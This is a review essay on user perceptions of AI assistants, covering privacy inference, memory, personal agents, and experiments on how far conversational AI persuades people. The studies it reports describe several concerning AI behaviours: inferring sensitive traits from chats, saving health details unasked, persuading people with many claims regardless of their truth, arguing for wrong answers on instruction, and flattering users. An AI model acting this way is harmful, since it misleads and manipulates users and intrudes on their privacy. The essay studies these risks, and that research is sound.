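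For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 American users about what empathy from a chatbot meant to them. Almost all thought the empathy was simulated, and most said a chatbot could not share their feelings or care about them. But they thought it could understand their situation and help, and said this led them to reveal more sensitive things.

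Participants judged that a chatbot understood them when it remembered details, asked perceptive questions and did more than repeat their own words. A language model gives people much better grounds for this judgment than ELIZA did, because ELIZA's users supplied the understanding themselves. One participant also valued advice that seemed based on scientific evidence and that a good friend might not know. These are also reasons to confide in a doctor, and they suggest that perceived competence can encourage disclosure.

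The interviewees were explaining their own behaviour, and their explanations may be wrong. The researchers also recruited only people who had already found a chatbot empathetic, and all 21 had used one for therapy or companionship. People who tried confiding in a chatbot and disliked it would be missing.

In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, 193 students talked to a scripted AI counsellor that revealed nothing about itself, a little, or deep emotions of its own. When the counsellor looked like a machine, students felt closest to it if it revealed a little and less close if it revealed deep emotions. The study measured closeness and trust, not what students told the counsellor. It supports the distinction between understanding and feeling, because it suggests that people can warm to a machine that does not seem to have feelings.

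Some of Cao's participants raised privacy worries without being asked. One pointed out that the law requires health professionals to protect what patients tell them, whereas nobody knows who might read what they type to a chatbot. This worry is about what a company might do with the information, not about being judged by the chatbot. It fits better with the idea that people weigh the risks of disclosure against the benefits than with the idea that they see no risk.

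Usefulness also explains more of what people disclose in ordinary conversations than low fear of judgement does. Fear of judgement has little to do with why someone gives ChatGPT their employment history, and most personal data in the donated chat histories appeared while people were asking for advice or help with a task. Low fear may matter more for confessions that need no answer, such as admitting to a grudge. People might make those confessions to a less capable assistant just as readily, or more so.

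The question about ibuprofen and lithium combines the two. The person may prefer to ask a machine because a pharmacist might react to the word "lithium", but would not ask a machine that seemed unable to answer. Perceived competence could therefore determine whether the person reveals the prescription at all, even if they would be more careful about what else they told a machine that seemed cleverer still.

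## Whether users know what a familiar assistant can do

People who ask an assistant about a prescription may not know what else the assistant can infer about them, what it will remember, or how much it has changed since they first used it. The worry about capable assistants that seem simple depends on users not knowing these things. Language models have clearly become good at inferring things about their users, and users are poor at judging what a model can infer. But the evidence that people think AI is simple is much weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite.

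### How a model works out what nobody told it

Suppose someone types: "Tell my boss I'll be late on Thursday. My blood test has to be exactly 12 hours after my tablets, and I'm getting the tram because hook turns still scare me. Keep it short, I'm busy planning Mum's 60th." A language model can make a reasonable guess at this person's city, age and diagnosis, although the message states none of them.

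The city is the easiest. A hook turn is a right turn from the left-hand lane, which drivers in central Melbourne make at some junctions to keep out of the way of trams. Suppose that 1 user in 100 lives in Melbourne, and that Melburnians are 20 times as likely as other people to mention a tram and 500 times as likely to mention a hook turn. These figures are invented, but they show how clues combine. If the clues are independent, the odds that the writer lives in Melbourne are

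(1/99) × 20 × 500 ≈ 101 to 1,

or about 99%. The tram alone would have given a chance of only about 17%.

Most women have their children between 20 and 40, so someone whose mother is turning 60 is probably between 20 and 40 too. The illness is harder to infer. Doctors time blood tests this way to check how much of a drug is in the body, commonly lithium but also a few other drugs. If the same person had asked last month why their tablets made them so thirsty, lithium would be more likely. A language model reaches similar conclusions without calculating the probabilities explicitly, because it has learned from vast amounts of text which details tend to go together.

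Current research on this began with *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023), which showed that language models could infer attributes such as location, age and income from people's Reddit posts with high accuracy. Researchers had long predicted bloggers' age and gender from their writing, but language models made such guesses more accurate and much easier to produce in bulk.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested the idea on real chat histories. Users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated everything they had typed to ChatGPT, about 1.24 million messages. Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, classified 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information. Half the users had revealed personal information within the first 14% of their history. The most common subjects were work and education (25% of the flagged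 messages), lifestyle and habits (19%), and mood or personality (12%). People rarely stated their age (1.5%) or gender (0.3%) outright.

The researchers then removed messages in which users directly stated details such as their age, gender, religion or ethnicity. They asked the same model to guess the country, gender and age bracket of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. The paper's figures for each group imply the following results.

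| | Users the model got right | Users it would get right by always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket | 52% | 40% |

The model was good at guessing users' countries, but at guessing gender it was not much better than a program that always guessed male. When it got the country or gender right, it usually needed only the first 5% of the user's history.

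The result for countries is less impressive than it looks because Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese, which nearly gives away their country. Zaman and Garimella also give inconsistent accounts of whether they removed place names before the test, so some messages may still have named a city. But Llama 3.3 is far weaker than the best models of December 2026, which could probably infer more from the same messages.

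Many of the model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to label people who asked technical questions as men and people who wrote fluent English as US residents. It classified only half the women correctly and put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. If the model mislabelled a Pakistani engineer as American, her nationality would stay private, but a company that relied on the guess would treat her as an American.

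### Guessing what a model can infer

Some people might anticipate these inferences and choose their words accordingly. *Beyond PII* (personally identifiable information), by Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), tested whether people anticipate them by showing 240 American adults short comments written by a language model in the style of online posts. Each comment allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes, such as the writer's occupation or place of birth. In one, the writer described a ghost said to haunt a palace in Munich, which revealed the location. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute, without knowing that only one was correct.

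Participants rated the correct attribute "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time, compared with the 40% expected from random answers, since those are two of the five options. Only 8% of participants spotted all four of the inferences they were shown, and 14% spotted none. Participants did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Those who used chatbots every day did no better than those who rarely used them.

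These figures slightly understate how well people did. Wang and colleagues also report a score that gives credit for ruling out attributes the text did not reveal, and the two averages together imply that participants correctly ruled out about two thirds of those. So participants could, to some extent, tell revealing details from innocent ones. Some of the official answers are also debatable. One comment said that people respected the writer more for driving them around after turning 30, and the official answer was that the writer drove a taxi, which a participant could reasonably doubt.

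In other ways, the experiment probably overstated how well people spot revealing details. The participants knew they were looking for clues, whereas someone writing to their boss is thinking about what they need to say. They were also reading strangers' comments, and people may find it harder to notice revealing details about their own lives, which seem ordinary to them.

Participants missed some inferences that a model could make and imagined others that it could not. For example, when a comment revealed where the writer was born, 57% of participants thought that a model could infer where the writer lived now. Underestimating AI would explain only the missed inferences. These participants seem to have known that a model can infer things, but not which details it would use.

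When the researchers revealed the correct attribute, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four of their comments and 28% were not concerned about any, but the comments were not about the participants themselves. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chat histories. Each person rated up to 12 inferences. Participants picked half of these themselves, and software picked the other half for being sensitive.

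Most of the 18 participants were curious rather than upset. Comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, and participants thought 77% of the inferences were accurate. But 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman said "Oh, my God, it knows" when she read that she might be socially isolated.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. Comfort averaged 1.7 for the 23 inferences rated as both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.2 for the 12 rated as intrusive but not surprising. Fifteen of the 18 participants also wondered how the system could have known something. These were frequent users who rated their familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5, so the general public might be more surprised. Average comfort may have been so high because people who worry about their privacy are less likely to hand over their chat history to a research tool.

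### What assistants store, and what users think they store

An assistant needs access to both conversations to connect a blood test the user mentioned on Thursday with thirst they mentioned last month. Monteiro and colleagues distinguish memory, which holds facts the user stated, from inference. A memory might record that someone has timed blood tests, and an inference might be that they have bipolar disorder. Deleting the memory would not necessarily remove the inference if the assistant had already stored it.

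ChatGPT's memory feature saves short notes about a user and draws on them in later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,050 of these notes from the donated histories of 80 users. Only 84 notes, or 4%, followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to save something. The researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests that were phrased differently, but probably not enough to change the overall result.

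The researchers used GPT-4o to label the notes' contents. It found psychological information in 52% of the notes, such as one user's fear of failure over career decisions, but that category is broad and includes preferences and plans, which people may be happy for an assistant to know. More seriously, 35% of participants had health information in their saved notes, although OpenAI's documentation indicates that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks. The labels are rough, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on what counted as personal data.

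Users have very different ideas about how an assistant's memory works. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly in their early twenties. Some believed that a model's memory lasts only as long as the chat window is open, and would start a new chat to clear it. Others thought the model remembered conversations by adding them to its training data. One participant was not sure that a memory feature existed, and even an AI researcher in the group had never used it.

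The first belief was once correct for ChatGPT, which used to start every conversation afresh. Some users make the opposite mistake. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes a person who asked a model to repeat an instruction from an earlier session. The model replied that it kept nothing between sessions. Whether a belief about memory is correct therefore depends on the assistant, and can change with an update. Users can also misjudge chatbots that join group chats on services such as WhatsApp and Discord. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey in which many participants underestimated how much data such bots could access, including deleted messages.

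People confide in assistants even though most seem to know the risk. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu et al., 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% of them called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. On average, respondents doubted that their conversations would stay private. Even so, 47% said they discussed health with ChatGPT, and 35% said they discussed their finances.

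Users were less accurate about what would protect them. Tran and colleagues asked them to judge hypothetical cases in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations. They found this more acceptable if they had consented, or if someone had first anonymized the conversations or removed identifying details. Whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company made no detectable difference. Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that removing identifying details protects people less than they assume, since it leaves many of the clues in place.

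Better knowledge might not make people more careful either. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) studied people who use chatbots for emotional support and found that those who knew a lot about companies' data practices were not reliably more concerned or cautious. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students do everyday tasks with a chatbot, such as drafting emails. The students showed little concern for privacy until a warning appeared. Ten students are too few to generalise from, but it is plausible that people who know about a risk forget it while doing a task.

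### Whether people notice what AI can do

People may also fail to notice that an assistant has improved. In Mao and colleagues' Reddit experiment, adding topic tags and a fact-check to an assistant's summary of a post did not reliably make the assistant seem more intelligent. Even so, 96% of those who saw all three functions noticed that it had done more than one thing. The extra functions made a stronger impression on people who scored higher on a test of AI knowledge.

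Mao and colleagues also had the assistant explain its output to half the participants, but the explanations did not make it seem more intelligent. A quarter of those who received an explanation did not notice it.

These results suggest that people can see a new feature without changing their general opinion of the system. However, summaries and fact-checks were already ordinary features when the experiment took place in July 2026. People might well change their opinion of a kitchen speaker that had only ever set timers if it began discussing their marriage with them.

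The metaphor survey by Cheng and colleagues is more direct evidence against the idea that AI seems mundane. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked a representative sample of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like...". The most common answers compared it to a tool such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%) or an assistant (8%). Software then scored each answer by how close its meaning was to words associated with competence and warmth. All 20 common types of metaphor scored as competent, and all except "thief" scored as warm.

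Most Americans did not see AI as incapable, but a machine can seem both competent and mundane. The search engine, a very ordinary technology, was among the metaphors that scored highest for competence. People who think of an assistant as a search engine probably expect it to be very good at finding answers, but they may not expect it to infer what they are like.

The comparison with search is not reassuring. Zaman and Garimella also obtained Google and YouTube histories from 212 of their Indian users. Llama 3.3 inferred age, education and voting preference better from ChatGPT conversations, but gender, religion and income better from searches.

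Cheng and colleagues found that over the survey period the metaphors became 41% warmer and 34% more likely to make AI seem human, but implied 8% less competence. Language models improved a great deal over the same months, so perceived competence does not seem to have followed actual capability. But the fall was small and may come partly from the method. More people compared AI to a friend and fewer to a computer, and the software scored "friend" lower for competence than "computer", though someone who starts calling AI a friend may not think it is less able.

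The survey also ended more than two years ago and asked about AI in general. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey from April, found that 200 American adults readily described current AI agents as socially intelligent, mostly because of how the agents behaved. But for some questions, the researchers asked them to think of the most advanced agents they knew. People can be impressed by AI they have read about and still think the speaker in their kitchen does little more than set timers.

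### From kitchen timer to personal agent

Amazon's Alexa is a clear example of an assistant that changed while keeping its name. It launched in 2014 on the Echo, a speaker that many people used for timers, music and the weather. In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a version rebuilt on language models. It could hold a conversation, remember what users told it and carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant. Many Echo owners could get it on the speaker they already had.

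Amazon's handling of recordings changed as well. In 2019, after reports that its staff listened to some of them, Amazon let users opt out of human review. A few Echo models later gained a setting that turned speech into text on the device and sent Amazon only the text. Amazon withdrew that setting on 28 March 2025, saying its new AI features relied on cloud processing. It moved the affected owners to a setting under which it deletes recordings after processing them.

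An owner who ignored the announcements could therefore have kept talking to the same speaker while its abilities and its use of recordings changed. This shows that the worrying case is possible, but not that it is common. There seems to be no study of what Alexa owners thought of it before and after the upgrade. Many must have noticed the difference, since Amazon advertised the upgrade heavily and the speaker could now hold a conversation. But advertisements for an assistant describe how it can help its owner and rarely mention what it could infer about them.

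Appearance can also make a machine seem harmless. In *Cuteness as a "Dark Pattern" in Home Robots* (2019), Lacey and Caudwell argued that the big eyes and small bodies of many home robots work like a dark pattern, a design that tricks people into acting against their own interests. A cute robot gives its owner immediate pleasure, which distracts from longer-term questions such as where the data goes. It also prompts affection, which it can record as data about the owner's emotions.

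Lacey and Caudwell did not test their theoretical argument. Cuteness also makes a robot seem friendly, so even if they are right, it may not work by making the robot seem stupid. In McKee's token game, people at first gave more to an AI partner they thought was warm, whatever they thought of its competence. An owner might trust a cute robot completely while knowing it is a sophisticated machine.

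Users are less likely to think a personal agent can only do simple tasks like setting timers, because they have to give it access to their accounts. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots, agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

Tran and colleagues' participants were on average unwilling to let a chatbot see their email, search history or device, even in exchange for a subscription worth $200. Yet Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. These facts are compatible, because those 10 million are a small minority and some may not have connected anything important. But some may also be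 using a product they had said they would refuse, as people have done before.

Another experiment suggests that people do become wary once they know what an agent can access. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 450 Americans for personal information, including things they would not want colleagues or relatives to know. An agent then spoke for each person in a simulated group chat, after the researchers had explained what it could access and what it could do without asking. People worried more about privacy and trusted the agent less when it could access everything than when it could access nothing.

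But on average, an agent that sent messages without asking worried people no more than one that needed approval for every message. Their concern seems to have depended more on what information the agent had than on how freely it could act. Ordinary users may also be less wary than these participants, because they agree to permissions once and don't usually watch the agent use their secrets minutes later.

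People who give an agent access to their accounts can disclose a great deal without typing any of it. The person who asked about ibuprofen chose to type the word "lithium", but an agent with access to their email could have found it in a pharmacy receipt or a clinic's appointment reminder before they asked anything about their health. How competent the agent seems could still affect whether people connect their email.

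## How far conversational AI sways people, and why, 2023 to 2026

The algorithms in the earlier experiments on advice usually gave people a number and no reasons. A language-model assistant can argue for its advice and answer objections, so even people with a low opinion of it may come to agree with it. Researchers now have good measurements of how much these systems change people's minds, but they know less about whether the systems persuade people by seeming competent.

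The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, compiles many of these measurements. In one experiment with 25,982 people, messages written by language models moved opinions on policy by 9 percentage points, and human-written messages moved them by 8. In another, talking to an AI shifted people's beliefs about trivia answers by 17 points, and talking to a person shifted them by 9. Language models did no better than humans when researchers compared their work with real covert propaganda (21 points for the models and 23 for the humans).

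Larger models are more persuasive, but the gain is gradual. In one study in the review, the estimated gain was about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. At that rate, doubling a 9-point effect would take 100,000 times as much computing power. Training a model on whether it convinced its users also makes it more persuasive, and companies could use this method to double the effect sooner.

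### Against expert persuaders

Most of the humans in those comparisons had no special skill at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled persuaders. In three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a human or an AI persuader without saying which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

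The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, people who had finished near the top of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight hours on paid research. Forty-three of them returned for a second attempt after coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

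| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI therefore moved opinion by about 13 or 14 points. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the different groups of humans.

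A fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, Claude increased the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but many people talk to an assistant every day, and no one has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

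The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. In daily life, people might resist an AI more, or might listen more to a friend than to a debating champion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is common outside experiments or works better than human manipulation in those settings. But much of that evidence concerns propaganda campaigns, which have to find an audience, whereas an assistant's users have already come to it with a question.

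### Facts, detail and tone

People might think an AI is competent because it is labeled an expert, because its arguments seem well informed, or because they have seen it get things right before. One of these reasons can easily be present without the others, as when a kitchen speaker with an unimpressive reputation argues well.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the AI's persuasive advantage came from its arguments. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37.

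Participants rated the limited AI about 12 points lower out of 100 for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. They also rated it lower for how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was, but by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved.

However, the claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants were barely more likely to feel that a persuader had made things up when more of its claims were false. People therefore seem to be persuaded by how well informed an argument looks, even if it isn't well informed.

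The limits on the AI changed message length, speed and the number of claims together, so it is unclear which of these mattered. Short, slow messages also give people more time to think of objections. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but the link between claims and persuasion is only a correlation.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested the role of facts more directly. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 then argued against it, tailoring its argument to the reasons each person had given. Average confidence fell 10.9 points, from 80.5 to 69.6. In other versions of the conversation, the researchers changed one feature at a time.

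| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people and not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the facts was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, GPT-4 told stories and appealed to people's empathy, which did much less to change their minds. In a second experiment, using GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the person's belief had an estimated 79% of the effect of a whole conversation, so rapport built up over several exchanges can't be the main reason these systems persuade people.

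Warning people about the AI's aim made no clear difference to how far it swayed them, although the persuasion knowledge model suggests that knowing the aim might have helped them resist. But each comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so it could have missed a warning that weakened the effect by a third.

The version with short replies seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about the number of claims, because it contained about a third fewer claims and worked at least as well. The conflict may only be apparent. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasion against the logarithm of the number of claims, so that each doubling counts equally. Their limited AI made 12 claims where the ordinary one made 37, and its effect was 4.2 points smaller. GPT-4 went from 26.2 claims to 17.7 when it kept its replies short. If the same relation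 held for conspiracy theories, the expected loss would be

4.2 × ln(26.2 / 17.7) / ln(37 / 12) ≈ 1.5 points,

which is far too small for Costello and colleagues to have detected. The other possibility, which they prefer, is that a few facts that address a person's own reasons do more than a large number of general ones.

Neither team varied perceived competence separately from the evidence. An AI that tells stories when someone asks about the moon landing gives fewer reasons to change one's mind, but it may also seem less competent. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary how competent a message sounds while keeping its facts the same.

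Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, came close to doing this by varying the tone. They showed 304 Americans factual claims and opinions, asked how strongly they believed each one, and asked again after an AI had commented on it. Some comments hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure", some stated their point plainly, and others used phrases such as "undoubtedly". The researchers also varied how many facts, statistics and cited sources the comments contained.

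More detailed comments moved people further towards the AI's position and made them more likely to change sides. Beliefs moved by 10.6 points on average after hedged comments, 15.6 after plain ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Plain comments also made people more likely to change sides than hedged ones did, but emphatic comments did not reliably do so.

This is some of the better evidence that sounding competent increases influence, because the tone changed while the facts stayed the same. It suggests that an AI loses influence by sounding unsure but gains none by insisting. However, Wu and colleagues did not ask people how competent the AI seemed. Hedges are also useful information, since it makes sense to give less weight to an answer when its source admits it may be wrong.

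### Calling it an expert

Labels are a cleaner test of reputation. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and showed the rest no label.

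The messages increased support by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. The message labeled "expert AI" was about 1 point less persuasive than the one labeled "human expert" and 0.1 points more persuasive than the unlabeled one. Most people believed the labels, so disbelief cannot explain the result. Given the margins of error, calling the author an expert AI could have had a small effect on persuasion, but probably no more than about 2 points in either direction.

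This is fairly strong evidence that praising an AI adds little to a good argument, but weaker evidence about perceived competence in general, because no participants were told that the author was incompetent. Hovland and Weiss found a large difference between Oppenheimer and Pravda, not between Oppenheimer and an anonymous author. A label such as "basic chatbot" might reduce persuasion even though "expert AI" does not increase it. GPT-4o's messages also cited evidence and expert support, which may have made them credible whoever the author was.

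The conspiracy experiments fit this result. Costello and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which believing the AI was a human expert made little difference to how far people's beliefs fell. When people in their own first experiment explained why their belief had fallen, they cited facts and logic far more often than the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. People may not know what changed their minds, and most would probably rather credit the evidence than admit to deferring to a machine, but the experimental comparisons support their account.

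People who trusted AI more were swayed somewhat more. Costello and colleagues combined data from three experiments with 2,594 people, who had rated their trust in new AI technologies on a seven-point scale beforehand. Each extra point of trust was associated with an effect on belief about 2 points larger. People with fairly low trust still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than a control group did. Trust in AI is not the same as believing it competent, and people who trust AI may differ in other ways, such as being more willing to change their minds.

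Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found in *Label Over Logic?* that labels can matter a great deal, though not in the way the asymmetry claim predicts. In their experiment, 505 people judged the reasoning in comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. One argued that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Everyone rated the comments on the same 1-to-5 scale, but each group read a different account of who had written them.

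| What people read about the author | Average rating of the fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| A human | 3.35 |
| A human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| An AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| An AI | 2.53 |
| Nothing | 2.40 |

People were much more forgiving of bad reasoning when they thought a human was mainly responsible for it. They also trusted the human commenters more and finished the study sooner, which may mean they checked the logic less carefully. The labels made no such difference for comments without a fallacy.

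People rated comments labelled as an AI's about as logical as comments with no label, so there was no sign that they deferred to a machine. They rated comments labelled as a human's more logical, although the label did not identify the human as an expert. People may have judged a fellow human more generously, which has more to do with warmth than competence. It is unclear why they did not do the same for comments with no label. The study did not measure whether the comments changed people's opinions.

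### Learning whether an assistant is right

People who use the same assistant every day can judge it by its track record as well as its description. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on whether people adjust to an assistant that keeps getting things right or wrong.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions and said how confident they were. Most were about physics or probability, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. Participants then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

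The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. If participants had learned from its record, those whose adviser had always been right should have yielded to it more often.

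Some people would change their answer anyway, particularly if they had been guessing. The researchers estimated the chance of this as

(1 − *c*) / 2,

where *c* is the person's confidence in their first answer, from 0 to 1. Someone with no idea would switch half the time, while someone who was 95% sure would switch only 2.5% of the time.

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The second repeated the experiment with 128 students who never saw the answers. Both ended with a question the student felt unsure about, so about 40% would have switched by chance.

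The AI had a harder task in the third experiment, where it always argued for the wrong answer to the final question, which was the one each of the 420 students had answered correctly and most confidently. The researchers randomly decided who saw the correct answers along the way. They also gave half the students only a single line from the "LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct, without reasons or a conversation. Only about 3% would have switched by chance.

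In the fourth experiment, online participants talked either to OpenAI's GPT-5 or to another participant with the same instructions. The researchers called both "an advisor", and everyone saw the correct answers. People felt sure about the last question, whether or not they were right.

| Who gave way on the last question | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
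| Experiment 1: unsure, saw answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure, saw no answers | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: sure and correct, saw answers | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: sure and correct, saw no answers | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Experiment 3: one-line hint, saw answers | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| Experiment 3: one-line hint, saw no answers | 19% | not tested | 16% |
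| Experiment 4: AI adviser, saw answers | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| Experiment 4: human adviser, saw answers | 51% | 45% | not tested |

When people could see the correct answers, an AI's record strongly affected whether they followed it. In the third experiment, 67% followed an assistant that had always been right, and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. Both assistants were wrong this time, so the result also shows that a good record can mislead people. The 67% gave up a correct answer they had felt almost certain about.

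When people were not shown the correct answers, the assistant's record on four earlier questions had no detectable effect on how often it persuaded them. The assistant that had answered all four wrong persuaded 48% of them, and the one that had answered all four right persuaded 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who were unsure to begin with, the figures were 89% and 90%.

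### Trust that starts high

People relied heavily on the assistant from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to rely on it more as it proved reliable. Across all conversations in the fourth experiment, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. The gap was already there in the first conversation. When the adviser disagreed with them, 83% gave way to the AI and 50% to a human.

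After that, reliance mainly fell. In the first experiment, where people saw the answers, the share who gave way to the adviser that was right half the time dropped from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth. For the adviser that was always wrong, it dropped from 56% to 35%. In the second experiment, where people saw no answers, reliance did not clearly change. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it only when they see evidence of mistakes. This matches what Dietvorst and colleagues found with a statistical model.

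An AI's record of being right may still add to its influence. In the fourth experiment, the share of people who gave way to the always-right AI rose only from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, which could be chance. But the last conversation was harder for the AI to win, because it argued for a falsehood half the time, whereas in the first it argued for the truth. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned, the share rose from 74% to 90%.

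It is also hard to tell how much of this early reliance is trust and how much is a response to good arguments. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often didn't understand the question. Even when defending the correct answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5, so people could have preferred the AI's advice without any prior opinion of AI.

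The one-line hints help separate the effect of trust from the effect of argument, because they gave people nothing to go on except the source. Among students who saw no correct answers, 16% to 19% abandoned an answer they had felt almost sure of because a hint contradicted it. Only 3% would be expected to do so by chance, so students had some trust in the source from the start. But conversations persuaded more than twice as many, which suggests that argument had more influence than reputation. The instructions described the source of the hint as "an experimental AI assistant", and people might defer more to a product they know.

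The fourth experiment also offers weak evidence that believing an adviser is an AI does not in itself make people more likely to give way. About half the people with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI, and they gave way about as often as those who thought they were talking to a person (the rates were 51% and 47%). The evidence is weak because the researchers did not choose who would make the mistake.

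People's opinion of an assistant also predicted their behaviour less well than the asymmetry claim suggests. In the first experiment, 61% of students gave way to the always-wrong assistant just before rating its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average. In the second, students recognised that the always-right assistant had made fewer mistakes than the always-wrong one, but they had followed both equally. People can apparently notice that an assistant is unreliable and still find its next argument convincing.

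Even students who knew that the assistant was often wrong could not tell why. They thought the always-wrong assistant was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. This matters when an assistant also sells things, because a user who blames a bad recommendation on incompetence will not look for a motive.

People were also more likely to give way later when the language model flattered them in its first message, even after the researchers controlled for how much they had disagreed at the outset. But people may be easier to flatter when they are already starting to agree, so only an experiment that assigned flattery at random could show that it works. If flattery does work, some of the AI's influence comes from seeming friendly.

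These figures probably overstate how easily AI sways people in ordinary life. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and few people care about questions such as how smooth a billiard ball is. The models were also instructed to defend wrong answers, unlike ordinary assistants.

In one respect, though, people may be easier to mislead when they ask real questions than in experiments. Language models had more trouble persuading people of a falsehood when those people were correct and confident than when they were unsure, and people mostly ask an assistant about things they are unsure of. Someone who asks about ibuprofen and lithium may have no confident belief to defend and won't be shown the correct answer afterwards.

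### The missing experiment

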